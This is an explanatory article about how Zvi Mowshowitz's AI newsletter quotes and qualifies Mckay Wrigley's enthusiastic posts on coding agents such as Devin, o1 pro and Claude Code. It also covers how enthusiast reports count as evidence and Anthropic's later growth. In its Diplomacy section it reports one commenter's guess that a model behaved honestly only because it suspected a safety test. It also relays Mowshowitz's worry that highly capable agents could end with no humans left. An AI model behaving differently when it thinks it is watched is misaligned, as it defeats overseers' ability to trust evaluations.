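# Mckay Wrigley's Posts in Zvi Mowshowitz's AI Newsletter

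## Who Wrigley and Mowshowitz are, and how the newsletter quotes people

*Don't Worry About the Vase* is a newsletter by the American writer Zvi Mowshowitz, mostly about artificial intelligence. Much of it consists of other people's posts, many of them from Twitter, with his comments around them. He quotes Mckay Wrigley, a developer who builds with AI tools and teaches other people to use them, usually with a warning that Wrigley is easily impressed. The quoted posts are enthusiastic and mainly about AI that writes software. Their value as evidence of AI progress depends partly on what Wrigley does for a living and partly on what Mowshowitz means by quoting someone.

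(The first name also appears as "McKay", for instance in Mowshowitz's post *Claude Codes* from January 2026, so a search for one spelling will miss some of the quotations.)

### Wrigley's work and what he sells

Wrigley quit law school for a coding bootcamp and posted his progress on Twitter. According to the notes for *Learn Anything. From Anyone. AI talk with Mckay Wrigley*, an ARK Invest podcast episode from the GPT-3 era, those posts helped him get a developer job after only six months. They also helped him get early access to GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI opened to selected developers in 2020. He used it to build LearnFromAnyone, a chatbot meant to teach any subject in the voice of a chosen personality, such as relativity from Einstein. The first version went viral within hours, but it also gave some toxic answers, which he discussed on the show.

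His most visible piece of software is Chatbot UI, which the hosting company Vercel lists as "A ChatGPT clone for running locally in your browser". It provides the chat window, and the user supplies access to a model from OpenAI or elsewhere. The repository dates from 11 March 2023, according to *chatbot-ui*, its entry in the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms. By May 2025 it had 31,158 stars (GitHub's form of bookmark) and 8,801 forks (copies other developers had made to work on), which are big numbers for a project under one person's name. The code had last changed in August 2024, though Wrigley's note at the top still promised a big update.

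On 3 April 2023, a few weeks after starting Chatbot UI, Wrigley (2023) posted a video of a GPT-4 coding assistant that he called Jarvis. He spoke to it, and it set up a project, wrote a web app, created a GitHub repository for the code and put the app online. "Jarvis is now reality," he wrote. Later in the thread, he said he had built it with Codewand, his own venture, whose first tool was coming out soon. The page he had Jarvis recreate was Codewand's email sign-up page, so the thread publicized his product as well as demonstrating GPT-4. He also mocked people who called the demo slow and pointless because a script could do the same job. He replied that software and AI were improving at lightspeed, which may be a fair point about the trend but doesn't answer the complaint about the demo.

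By 2025 his business was teaching. The Chatbot UI repository lists Takeoff, a site that sells courses on building software with AI, as the project's homepage. SaaS Browser, a software directory, lists Takeoff's unlimited course access, workshops, community support, and memberships with discounts for students and teams. Another directory entry, *jointakeoff.com* (2025), mentions a community of over 20,000 builders and a second edition of a course on Cursor, a code editor with AI built in. Such directories tend to reprint the seller's own copy, so the 20,000 figure is best read as Takeoff's claim.

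In *Claude Agent*, a short newsletter post, Wrigley (2025) declared himself "obsessed" with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. He introduced a video of ten ways to use it with the note-taking app Obsidian, and twice directed readers to his own lessons on the tool. Alastair (2025), in *Today's Pod Shot*, a newsletter of podcast summaries, credited the video with starting a "200-hour productivity journey".

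Wrigley sells instruction in AI coding tools, so his interest differs somewhat from a vendor's. He has taught both Cursor and Claude Code and doesn't especially need either to succeed. He benefits when people believe that the newest tool is a big deal and that using it well takes some learning. He promoted both beliefs in *My Thoughts on Claude Opus 4.5*, an essay from about two weeks after that model came out. He wrote that the model was the best for code and for agents, "and it's not close", and that anyone getting poor results from agents might have a "skill-issue" and should put in the time.

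None of this makes the praise wrong. Someone who sincerely believed that these tools were the future of programming might well sell courses on them. In the same essay he also conceded weak spots, such as the model's control of a computer's screen and mouse, which he called not ready for production. But the posts alone don't show whether the conviction or the business came first.

### The tools he was reporting on

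Simon Willison (2026), in *Agentic Engineering Patterns*, defines a coding agent as a tool that can both generate and execute code. Execution matters because it lets the agent run its code, read the error messages, make corrections and try again, often over many steps with little human help. With a chatbot, the user has to find out whether the code works.

An agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, files and instructions. Wrigley argued that the harness "matters almost as much" as the model, and that with a bad harness "you may as well have a bad model". When he says that a product has become dramatically better, the cause could be the model, the harness or both, and he mostly doesn't try to separate them. He also picks his own tasks, whereas researchers who use a benchmark score and compare models on a fixed set.

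Three products matter most for the quotations:

- **Devin** is a coding agent from the startup Cognition, which announced it in March 2024 as "the first AI software engineer" and opened it to paying customers that December, from $500 a month. The user assigns it a task, as one might to a junior colleague, and it works with its own command line, editor and browser.
- **o1 pro** is a mode of OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024 as part of a $200-a-month ChatGPT subscription. It spends more computation on each question before it answers. It isn't an agent: a programmer using it in ChatGPT pastes code in and copies the answer out.
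- **Claude Code with Opus 4.5** is a harness and a model, both from Anthropic. Claude Code came out as a preview in February 2025 and in full that May. It works in the programmer's own terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. Opus 4.5 followed in November 2025.

Several others agreed with Wrigley on the last of these. In *November Inflection*, Martin Fowler (2026), a well-known writer on software design, called the pairing of Opus 4.5 with the Claude Code harness a key moment for AI-assisted programming. On 4 January Willison (2026) wrote that the new models had tipped "across an invisible capability line" and could suddenly take on much harder coding problems. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Codes*, judged the combination of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code "for now, special". In *Claude Code, Claude Cowork and Codex #5*, he also relayed the view of Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of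 OpenAI, that AI coding went from basically not working to basically working in December, though it still needed human direction, taste and oversight.

That was a year ago, and the tools have advanced a good deal since. In August, Willison (2026) described a game project that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, worked on for 52 minutes. It would have cost him $23.28 at full price. His own part included asking why the raccoons had huge black spheres on them and then typing "Fix it". He now considers the ability to keep using tools over long sequences the most important characteristic of any model. On 24 November he published an article titled "Three LLM inflection points in twelve months".

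People at Anthropic are now asking how to keep order in code that Claude has written. In September, Willison (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that production code from Claude should meet a higher standard than human code. Cherny said "you can end up with a mess" without the checks Anthropic uses, including large numbers of tests, automated security reviews and daily runs of programs that look for crashes.

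### Mowshowitz and his newsletter

According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, Mowshowitz has been a professional trader, a game designer and competitor, and a startup founder. The game was mostly *Magic: The Gathering*, which he also wrote about for its official website. Wikipedia's article *Zvi Mowshowitz* adds that he founded Balsa Research, a policy think tank, and sits on the board of the Center for Applied Rationality. He isn't a software engineer by trade, and he worries openly about catastrophic risk from AI, so he has no obvious reason to talk up a coding tool.

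Mowshowitz says he usually publishes five posts a week, all free to read, and that he now considers himself a journalist. Reletter's *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a directory page from spring 2026, shows 1,146 issues in five years. The hosts of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution call the newsletter "the closest thing the field has to a running chronicle" in *Pick Your Poison*, an episode with him.

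The newsletter is built around a numbered weekly post, such as "AI #120", which covers the week's news under recurring headings. These include "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" and "Language Models Don't Offer Mundane Utility", where "mundane utility" is Mowshowitz's phrase for ordinary practical usefulness. Important new models get separate posts, which he tends to delay. When OpenAI released o3-Pro in June 2025, he wrote in *AI #120* that he would wait for more information before covering it, "as is my custom". The later coverage often includes a reaction post, which collects users' reports. For Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, Mowshowitz published three posts on consecutive days: one on Anthropic's documentation, one titled "Capabilities and Reactions", and one on the model's welfare.

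In January 2026, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #151* that Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's version of the same idea for office work, had for weeks made up a large portion of AI news. He would therefore move them out of the weekly posts and into their own updates, "at least for now". The separation was never complete, and the same issue has several asides about Claude Code. The new series soon covered OpenAI's Codex too, and had reached its seventh instalment by mid-April. In the eighth, he remarked that everyone had been going crazy for coding agents when he started, and that now a lot more people were.

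The quotations about Claude Code therefore appear in different places before and after mid-January 2026. The newsletter's primary version is on Substack, with copies on WordPress and the forum LessWrong, where the posts draw a separate set of comments. Mowshowitz warns that he often corrects posts after publication, so the website can differ from the email that subscribers received.

### How a quotation appears

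A quotation starts with a real name or a Twitter handle, such as "Gallabytes", sometimes followed by a remark in brackets. Often the remark just identifies the speaker, as in "Sundar Pichai (CEO Google)", or gives the timing, as in "Gallabytes (before o3 pro)". But Mowshowitz also uses the brackets to judge a post before the reader sees it. In *AI #120* he quotes a user, Ash Rust, who likes to tell models that a task is a matter of life and death so that they check their work. Mowshowitz adds "do not do this kind of lying" in brackets after Rust's name. He puts his warning about Wrigley's enthusiasm in the same place.

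Mowshowitz puts the post after a colon, then adds his comment if he has one. He may also give his view before the post. In *AI #151* he quotes Olivia Moore, who found Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, "absolutely insane with Opus 4.5". He introduces the quotation by saying that the agent had become "a lot better" and was best in class, and adds afterward that it can now be good, "but it is slow". Readers can easily compare Moore's enthusiasm with his cooler view.

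When Mowshowitz quotes someone without comment, he doesn't necessarily agree with them. In *AI #120*, he covered Dan Shipper's experiment in having language models play *Diplomacy*, a board game of alliances and betrayal, in which Claude Opus 4 reportedly couldn't bring itself to lie. He printed several reactions in a row without comment between them. One person guessed that the model was trying to pass what it thought was a safety test, another suspected that it habitually misses things in plain view, and a third thought it was genuinely cooperative and was signalling that. These are rival explanations, so he can't have been endorsing all of them. Before the quotes, he suggested that the prompter may have been at fault, or perhaps that Opus was smarter than everyone. After them, he discussed the behavior at more length and still left the question fairly open.

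Mowshowitz says he tries to indicate how much he doubts "the credibility of the sourcing" of each item, and that he will either flag or hold back anything that seems sufficiently iffy. He adds that he can't fully check everything. This commitment covers whether a post is a believable source, not whether he agrees with its conclusion. A quotation without comment still carries a little information, because he picked it from a great many posts and chose its heading. He presumably thought an excited report under "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility" was at least worth knowing about.

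Mowshowitz fixes typos and capitalization in what he quotes, moves paragraph breaks, sometimes turns a post into a numbered list, and condenses for length. He marks gaps with an ellipsis but typically leaves the other changes unmarked. He aims to keep all the relevant context and advises readers to check the original where it matters. It can matter quite a bit with Wrigley, since in the Jarvis thread he mentioned his own product below the post that most people would quote.

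## What the newsletter quoted from Wrigley, and what Mowshowitz added

Mowshowitz was quoting Wrigley by August 2023 and was still quoting him in January 2026. Over that time, AI products went from chat assistants to agents that could work largely alone, and Wrigley was delighted with nearly all of them. Mowshowitz mostly agreed that they were good but was usually less enthusiastic, and once he was alarmed by what Wrigley seemed to be looking forward to.

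These are the main passages, and there are probably others.

| Date | Product | Wrigley's claim | Caveat |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI coding help in general | A day without it would cost him too much | None |
| March 2024 | Devin | A half-hour recorded trial, and a forecast that AI will keep improving | "maximum acceleration guy" |
| December 2024 | o1 pro | So good that it "kind of shocked" him | "always the most impressed person" |
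| December 2024 | o1 pro with Claude Sonnet | A much better way of working | "professional impressed person" |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | "*easily* the best model for code" | "optimist in residence" |
| January 2026 | Claude Code with Opus 4.5 | "agi for devs" | "warning: often super excited" |

Mowshowitz quoted a joke by Wrigley in *AI #25* in 2023, under "Language Models Offer Mundane Utility". Wrigley wrote that he had wanted to code without AI for a day to find out how much faster it made him, but had never done it because the opportunity cost was too high, which he called "a great answer" to his question. The joke shows he was convinced that AI made him much faster, but it doesn't measure the speedup, since someone who overestimated what AI saved him would also refuse to give it up for a day. Mowshowitz added no comment.

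### Wrigley's half hour with Devin

In March 2024, Devin wasn't on sale yet, so most people had only Cognition's demos and the word of a few early users to judge it by. In his post on the launch, Mowshowitz said he would by default assume all demos were "supremely cherry-picked", meaning that a company makes many attempts and shows the best one.

Mowshowitz gave three reasons for thinking better of Devin. The first was that Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, had used it and said the demos weren't just cherry-picked. Mowshowitz considered him a credible source, although a LessWrong commenter pointed out that Collison was also an investor in Cognition. The second was Wrigley's video of himself using Devin for half an hour, which Mowshowitz said did "not feel like a cherry-picked example". The third was a Bloomberg article by Ashlee Vance.

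He didn't explain why the video struck him that way, but its length presumably helped. Cognition's demo lasted two minutes, and it's much harder to hide an agent's mistakes in a thirty-minute video. He added that some selection remained, "if only via the publication effect". People are less likely to post a video of a new tool if the session was dull.

Mowshowitz then warned that Wrigley was "very much a maximum acceleration guy", someone who wants AI to develop as fast as possible and thinks everything is always great. He told readers to "calibrate for that", but still counted the video as "evidence Devin is for real".

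That conclusion means roughly that the demos weren't a trick. It leaves open whether Devin was useful in daily work. Later in the post, Mowshowitz said that nobody yet knew whether Devin had the full capabilities people were describing. He was keen to use something like it, "if it is half as good as these demos say it is". But he couldn't see how to let an agent run arbitrary code on his computer without risking his files and accounts, so he was judging Devin from other people's reports.

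Mowshowitz had set out a standard for this kind of evidence in *AI #25*, during an argument about whether GPT-4 could reason. He wrote that showing a system doing something is enough to establish that it can. It needn't succeed on the first try, but it can't have taken a thousand tries either. Wrigley's video does fairly well by that standard. It's weaker evidence of how often Devin would succeed at other tasks, which is what a buyer would want to know.

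### Learning to code, and cold fusion

Mowshowitz found more to argue with in the replies to Wrigley's post than in the video. A user called vanosh found it "kinda scary", couldn't see companies choosing humans over Devin, and wondered about having studied HR. Wrigley answered, "Learn to code! It makes using Devin even more useful."

Mowshowitz accepted Wrigley's advice for the near term, but not as a lasting answer to vanosh's worry. He thought an agent that needs direction makes people who understand code more valuable, until there are so many coders that they are already writing all the software anyone needs, or until the AI can do the work without them. He expected that point to be "a ways off". He didn't think people in other jobs would be safe once it came, and he doubted that plumbing and hoping for the best would be much of a plan.

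Another user, James, imagined a future GPT-5 or GPT-6 with the equivalent of a very high IQ, connected to an agent. People would ask it to "solve cold fusion" and walk away for six months. (Cold fusion would be nuclear fusion at around room temperature, a cheap source of energy if anyone could make it work.) Wrigley replied "Exactly". He said people make the mistake of assuming that AI won't improve, and he was amazed by how many people in tech do this.

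The cold fusion line is therefore James's, though Wrigley clearly endorsed it. Mowshowitz began his response with "Um. I. Uh." He didn't think they had considered what it would mean if a person could solve cold fusion by typing a request into a terminal. He asked, "What else could you type into that computer terminal?" A system that capable could do almost anything else someone asked, and he called the chance of an outcome with no humans left "rather high".

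He did not dispute the forecast itself. He expected agents to improve a lot once GPT-5 and its rivals arrived. He agreed with another user that automating software engineering was at least three to five years away, and remarked that this was not many years. He said he wasn't worried about Devin as it then existed, which couldn't have built its own successor unaided.

Both men expected rapid progress but disagreed about whether to welcome it. The caveat "maximum acceleration guy" is therefore partly about Wrigley's attitude toward that progress, and only partly about his ability to judge a coding tool. Someone could be badly wrong about the dangers of AI and still accurately describe what Devin did in half an hour.

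Mowshowitz also quoted an exchange from the same thread in which Kevin Siskar asked whether Wrigley would build an agent interface into Chatbot UI, and Wrigley said it was in the works. The demonstration drew attention to Wrigley's own software, as Jarvis had a year earlier, but Mowshowitz did not comment on this.

### The 13.8% figure

Mowshowitz made his own error in the Devin post, writing that Devin could do "actual real jobs on Upwork", a marketplace for freelance work, 13.8% of the time. Later in the post, he again described the figure as a share of Upwork projects, "presumably the easiest" ones.

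The number was really Devin's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues, which are bug reports or requests for changes to a software project. The agent gets the issue and the project's code and has to write a change that passes tests it can't see. Deedy, one of the users he quoted in the same post, had named the benchmark correctly.

The difference matters because the issue is already written down and tests determine whether the agent has solved it, while a freelancer has to work out what the client wants, often from a vague description, and then satisfy the client. A 13.8% success rate at paid freelance work would have been a considerably more striking claim. Although Mowshowitz was the more cautious commentator, this error was his, not Wrigley's, and it made Devin sound closer to replacing a freelancer than the evidence did.

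Newer models have far surpassed Devin's score. Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, from February 2026, that Opus 4.6 scored 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%. The Verified version is a smaller set of problems that people have checked, so the comparison with Devin isn't exact, but the gap is far too large to be explained by the different problem sets. These results support Wrigley's complaint about people who assume AI won't improve.

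One reader who commented on the Devin post at LessWrong was still too optimistic, betting at even odds that some agent would pass 80% on SWE-bench within six months. The reader lost and paid. Opus 4.5 arrived about twenty months after Devin's announcement.

### o1 pro: a shock and a workflow

In December 2024, Mowshowitz collected reactions to o1 and o1 pro in *o1 Turns Pro*. He introduced Wrigley as someone "you can always count on" and called him "always the most impressed person", but said that this one "does hit a bit different".

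Wrigley wrote that o1 pro was significantly better than he anticipated, and that no model had ever shocked him like this on release. He took a screenshot of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, asked four popular models to write code that cloned it in one attempt, and invited his followers to guess which result came from o1 pro. He said he would pay "a stupid sum of money" to use the model through OpenAI's API, which lets other programs call it. He told people who cared about benchmarks to try it on "normal stuff".

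The Coinbase test is a bit more structured than the other praise, because four models got the same task. But Wrigley chose the page, and each model had only one attempt at it. Copying a screenshot mainly tests whether a model can reproduce how a website looks. It shows very little about whether the code behind the page could manage an account or carry out a trade.

Mowshowitz didn't say what was different about this one. Most likely, Wrigley meant that he was more excited about o1 pro than he had been before, which is informative even from someone who is always impressed. But his wording doesn't show degrees of excitement very well. He wrote "it's not close" about o1 pro, and again about Opus 4.5 a year later.

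Mowshowitz mostly agreed with Wrigley about the product. He called o1 pro a big jump for the kinds of problem it suited, and said he would be very surprised if professional coders weren't getting great value from it. He also shared Wrigley's impatience with benchmarks. Under the heading "Rule One", he wrote that for practical purposes evals, or tests of a model, are "negative selection". He seems to have meant that a bad score can rule a model out, but to find out whether a model with a good score is useful, "you need to try it out".

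Further down the same post, Mowshowitz quoted Wrigley on a practical question from a user called Gallabytes, who had asked how anyone put up with all the pasting back and forth that o1 required for code. This time he described Wrigley as a "professional impressed person" who was impressed with Google's latest experimental Gemini model as well "and is also a coder", which is a relevant credential for this question.

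Wrigley's answer was to divide the work. He sent the main request to o1 pro, which replaced the step he had been doing with Composer, a feature of the Cursor editor. It finished "a shocking number of tasks" in a single step. For small additions afterward he stayed inside Cursor and used Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's model, which could see the code already. (The text under Wrigley's name calls him "he", so Mowshowitz was evidently summarizing a post here and not reproducing it.)

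"This basic idea makes sense," Mowshowitz wrote, and he supplied the reasoning himself:

- o1 pro suits a problem that doesn't need much surrounding code to understand and that the programmer hopes to solve in one go.
- Sonnet suits small adjustments and produces cleaner code.
- If Sonnet keeps failing, it's worth the bother of moving everything over to o1 pro, or as he put it, to "pull out the bazooka".

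In his experience, most of the pain in programming comes when nothing works, so a slow and expensive model that helps only then could still be worth the price. He added that having o1 directly in the editor would be "ten times better" and would probably get him to pay for it.

Mowshowitz agrees with Wrigley more fully here than in any other passage, and his agreement hardly depends on trusting Wrigley's enthusiasm, since anyone who knew the limits of the two tools could judge the argument for themselves. The workflow is now badly outdated because agents such as Claude Code remove the need for pasting.

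### Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a quieter disagreement

Three months later, in *Gemini 2.5 is the New SoTA* ("state of the art"), from March 2025, Mowshowitz quoted Wrigley for readers who wanted "a super positive take". Wrigley's new favorite was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which he said was now easily the best model for code. He said it could really use its context of a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process. He also said it didn't "just agree with you 24/7" and that it "consistently 1-shots entire tickets", meaning it completed whole programming assignments on the first attempt.

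Mowshowitz agreed that Gemini was the model to use for reasoning and "raw intelligence". He said the replies to his request for reactions were the most positive he had seen. However, he advised readers to use Claude for code "that isn't especially tricky". He called Claude 3.7 "a monster for coding" and noted that it still led WebDev Arena, a ranking of models by the web applications they build.

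Mowshowitz never raised this with Wrigley directly, so a reader has to compare the advice at the top of the post with the quotation much further down. The two may not conflict if Wrigley had difficult tickets in mind. But he wrote "easily the best model for code" without that limit, and someone who took that literally would have chosen a different tool from the one Mowshowitz recommended for ordinary programming.

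Wrigley didn't expect the verdict to last. He wrote in the same post that models would "keep leapfrogging each other", so people should learn ways of working that they could use with whatever model came next. He then pointed them to a four-hour video. The advice is sensible, but it also suits Wrigley because he sells lessons.

Wrigley also urged Google to raise the model's usage limits and not to waste the moment. Logan Kilpatrick of Google DeepMind replied that they would "make it happen". Mowshowitz included this reply, which shows that Wrigley was talking to vendors as well as to other developers.

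### Warnings about other people

Mowshowitz also labeled Derya Unutmaz, who had earlier praised o1 pro for giving him ideas for a cancer therapy project. In *AI #129*, from August 2025, Mowshowitz quoted Unutmaz's claim that GPT-5-Pro performed at the level of leading clinical specialists, and added in brackets "warning: has gotten carried away in the past". Mowshowitz largely shared Unutmaz's view, and had just told readers that failing to consult AI on a complex or uncertain medical case was already malpractice ethically, if not yet legally.

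Mowshowitz's bracketed notes can also make a quote more credible. In *Claude Opus 4.5 is the best model available*, from late 2025, he quotes the AI researcher Jeremy Howard calling the model "a marvel" and marks this as an "admission against interest". The phrase comes from law, where a statement that harms the speaker's own position is easier to believe. Mowshowitz didn't say what Howard's interest was. He was similarly wary of his own audience in the same post, calling his Twitter followers "a heavily biased sample".

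In *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, Mowshowitz explained that he gives a full mix of the reactions he collects until he has enough, and after that tries to be representative. He listed the Gemini quotation from Wrigley outside that process, among posts from his general feed instead of those from the thread where he had asked for reactions, so its inclusion depended more on his own choice of what to pass on.

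### Claude Code and "agi for devs"

In January 2026, Mowshowitz quoted Wrigley in his first post to cover Claude Code at length. Mowshowitz wrote that reports of productivity with Claude Code and Opus 4.5 were "off the charts" and listed many of them, adding a bracketed note to Wrigley's: "warning: often super excited". Wrigley wrote that many people had finally had a proper chance to play with the combination over the holidays, and he called it "agi for devs". He thought another "oom" (order of magnitude) of new ideas and economic value was waiting, and that building had never been so much fun.

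AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. A version for one profession isn't general, so the phrase is more a slogan than a literal claim. An oom is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, but Wrigley didn't say what the factor applied to, so nobody could check the claim.

The remark about the holidays is more useful because it may explain why excitement about Opus 4.5, which came out in November, peaked in January. If Wrigley was right, many developers hadn't had time to try it properly until the holidays. The timing of the enthusiastic posts would then partly reflect when people were off work, so it may not show when the technology improved sharply.

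Mowshowitz didn't reply to Wrigley and went straight on to why someone might choose Claude Code over Cursor. He had little to object to, since he was using Claude Code heavily himself by this point, and a later section of the post is headed "Get Pretty Excited".

Shortly before Wrigley, the newsletter quotes Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, who said that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was "basically AGI" because anyone could now get custom software made with fairly high reliability. His claim is bolder than Wrigley's, since it isn't limited to developers, although Ball did give a reason. Mowshowitz put no warning beside Ball's name. He seems to base the caveat on a person's record of getting excited rather than on how bold the claim is.

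## The case for counting an enthusiast's report as evidence

Mowshowitz kept quoting Wrigley for years despite the warnings, so he presumably thinks the posts have some value as evidence even when discounted. The case for this rests partly on Wrigley's essay on Opus 4.5, which describes what a heavy user notices and other people may miss, and partly on how Mowshowitz collects reports and checks them against his own experience.

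### Wrigley's argument for delegating

In the December 2025 essay, Wrigley argued that every few generations a model "unlocks a new way of working". He wrote that GPT-4 did this for chat, Claude 3.5 Sonnet for code, and Opus 4.5 for agents, because agents could now work reliably for longer and finish real tasks. He compared the model to a Waymo driverless taxi. The passenger names a destination and the car goes there, and after a few rides this seems normal.

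A benchmark score doesn't directly show how much work someone can hand over to a model, and Wrigley advised finding out by trying. He told readers to trust the model more than they thought they should, give it more complex tasks and "look over its shoulder less". In his view, anyone who never had to reduce that trust wasn't trusting the model enough. This makes some sense, since a user who assigns only easy tasks won't discover what the agent can do. But a user who checks less also catches fewer mistakes, so the advice could make an agent seem more reliable than it is.

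His view that the harness matters almost as much as the model also supports listening to users. He is keen on "unhobblings", changes that let people use abilities a model already has. One example was Claude Code's new plan mode, in which the agent plans before it edits anything. He said it significantly improved performance on complex tasks. If he was right, a benchmark run with a different harness could miss much of the improvement, while people using the product would notice it quickly.

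The essay is more careful about details than its tone suggests. Besides admitting that the model's control of a screen and mouse was still "somewhat of a toy", Wrigley rated the model a good designer but not a world-class one. He also said that compaction, in which Claude Code summarizes the earlier part of a long conversation and carries on, used to cause a significant drop in performance and now caused a small one. Another user could check that claim, but not his remark that the tool was "indistinguishable from magic".

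He was also early, as the wider excitement didn't come until January. He was surprised that more people weren't treating the release as a major moment, and he blamed Thanksgiving and NeurIPS, a big machine learning conference, for delaying the discussion by two weeks. Enthusiasts try new tools soon after release, so their reports often arrive before better evidence does. But someone who praised every new model would also be early whenever one turned out to be important.

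### How his forecasts for Anthropic turned out

Wrigley expected the model to make Anthropic a lot of money. He wrote that the company's revenue had grown tenfold in each of the past three years, reaching $10 billion in 2025. His figures for 2023, from $1 million to $100 million, are a hundredfold increase. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said he wasn't sure the pattern would hold in 2026. Wrigley thought Amodei was probably right to doubt it, but still expected revenue at the end of 2026 to be "much higher than everyone expects". He also said he wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic passed OpenAI in valuation by early 2027.

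By 31 October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $81 billion a year, roughly eight times Wrigley's figure for 2025, with two months of the year left (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Growth has been uneven. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* describes executives trying to reassure investors after a slower third quarter. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, reports a surprisingly large one-month jump and the company's warning that growth may slow sharply. Wrigley gave no number and didn't say who "everyone" was, so nobody can score the forecast strictly, but it looks good so far.

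The valuation forecast came true early. At the end of September, The Straits Times' *OpenAI targets US$30 billion in funding at US$1.4 trillion value* (2026) reported that a new funding round might put OpenAI "back above" Anthropic, so Anthropic must already have passed it. In November OpenAI raised money at a lower valuation, $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. It closed its first day at $97 a share, which valued the company at $1.3 trillion, according to Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026).

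Whether Anthropic is still ahead depends on which shares one counts. The price had slipped to $91.88 by the close on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Using Bhuiyan's share count, the company is worth about $1.23 trillion, slightly less than OpenAI. But CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) valued it at more than $2 trillion when the shares briefly touched $114.99, which requires a larger share count. With that count, Anthropic would now be worth about $1.6 trillion.

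These forecasts count in Wrigley's favor because they suggest that he was excited about something other people would pay for. They are weaker evidence about Opus 4.5 itself, since Anthropic released several more models in 2026 and its revenue would reflect those too. Revenue growth also doesn't imply profit. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* that the company's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 and that it lost $42 billion in the same year. Wrigley didn't account for the costs when he wrote that Anthropic "will keep winning".

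### How Mowshowitz gathers and weighs reactions

Mowshowitz's "Rule One" is that benchmarks can rule a model out, but only use shows what it's good for. In *o1 Turns Pro*, he supported this by quoting two pseudonymous posters, Janus and Roon, who both told people to try o1 and mostly ignore the evaluations. He included a section on the scores in the same post, but he spent much more space on what users said.

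That post also shows why Mowshowitz would want Wrigley's report in the collection but not by itself. Wrigley said that o1 pro had shocked him. Riley Goodside, whom Mowshowitz introduced as relatively skeptical, wrote that it could rarely solve problems entirely beyond the ordinary o1. Mostly, Goodside said, things that worked half the time on o1 worked 90% of the time on o1 pro. Another user found it very useful for recalling facts but disappointing for math. A third preferred Claude Sonnet for programming because its code was easier to maintain. In an early poll, most of Mowshowitz's respondents said that o1 pro mostly wasn't worth $200 a month.

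Goodside and Wrigley could both be right. A programmer whose hard requests suddenly succeed nine times in ten might well be shocked, even if the model can do almost nothing new. But Goodside's report is more useful to a buyer because it describes the improvement.

A year later, in his post on Opus 4.5, Mowshowitz used separate headings for reactions from Anthropic's employees, unprompted posts, and replies to his own request. He said he had left some replies out but was "very much not cherry-picking", because every reaction he cut was positive. The published list was therefore less favorable than the replies he received. Some of the negative replies were also mild. John Hughes called Opus 4.5 an excellent model, but thought OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex was still "in a league of its own" for complex backend code.

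The respondents are still not typical. Mowshowitz warned that his Twitter followers are biased, then added "but so are my readers". The joke has a point, since a reader who resembles the respondents may care more about their opinion than about the average person's.

Mowshowitz's comparison between releases is a better defense. He wrote that no model since GPT-4 had come close to this level of universal praise. He asks much the same people each time, so if they always lean toward new models by about the same amount, an unusually warm response is still evidence about the model. The comparison would mislead if they had come to favor one company. Mowshowitz did report that his followers were "Claude fans, especially for coding", although they might prefer Claude because its models are good.

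Mowshowitz had no patience for the launch testimonials on Anthropic's website. He reprinted praise from executives at a dozen companies, including GitHub, Replit and Cursor, and gave up before the end. He said that ChatGPT's comments, as it transcribed the testimonials for him, grew "increasingly brutal" about how obviously they followed a fixed template. Several testimonials contained numbers, such as GitHub's claim that Opus 4.5 cut token use in half. But Anthropic could have filled a page with praise for almost any release, so the existence of the page is very weak evidence of the model's quality.

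Mowshowitz also adjusted for how much each company likes to promote itself. He wrote that OpenAI "loves hype" while Anthropic doesn't, and he considered this release badly underhyped. One of the few excited employees he quoted, Adam Wolff, had been tracking how long he could leave the agent to work alone. With Opus 4.5, it routinely worked for 20 or 30 minutes. Wolff also predicted that software engineering might be "done" as soon as the first half of 2026 and that people would soon stop checking generated code. Anthropic was still checking such code heavily in September. Wolff's observation is better evidence here than his forecast, because his job gave him a better view of the agent's current performance than of the future of software engineering.

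### Whether to wait for METR

Eli Lifland, a forecaster on the team behind *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, had responded to reports of faster coding with what Mowshowitz called "eyebrow-emoji style reactions". The team preferred to wait for a measurement from METR, a research organization that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long the tasks would take a person.

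Mowshowitz called this understandable and said that waiting had advantages, "but strictly speaking you don't get to do it". He didn't explain why, but the usual argument is that someone who expects METR to find a big jump after reading the reports already believes one has probably happened. Their forecast should reflect that now, though METR's result may later move it in either direction. Waiting for the measurement and relying on it alone gives the reports no weight.

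He followed his own advice. Earlier in 2025 he had pushed back his estimate of when very powerful AI would arrive. After Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3, he partly reversed that change.

The argument doesn't show how much a forecaster should update on a report, which is the difficult part. A forecaster who can't tell how biased the reports are might overreact to every new model. Waiting a few weeks for METR's results could then be a sensible habit, even if it isn't strictly correct.

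### His own coding projects

By January 2026, Mowshowitz could compare the reports with two projects of his own. One was a set of browser tools that update a newsletter post's table of contents, copy the post from Substack to WordPress and Twitter, and paste in a tweet as a formatted quotation with a link to the original.

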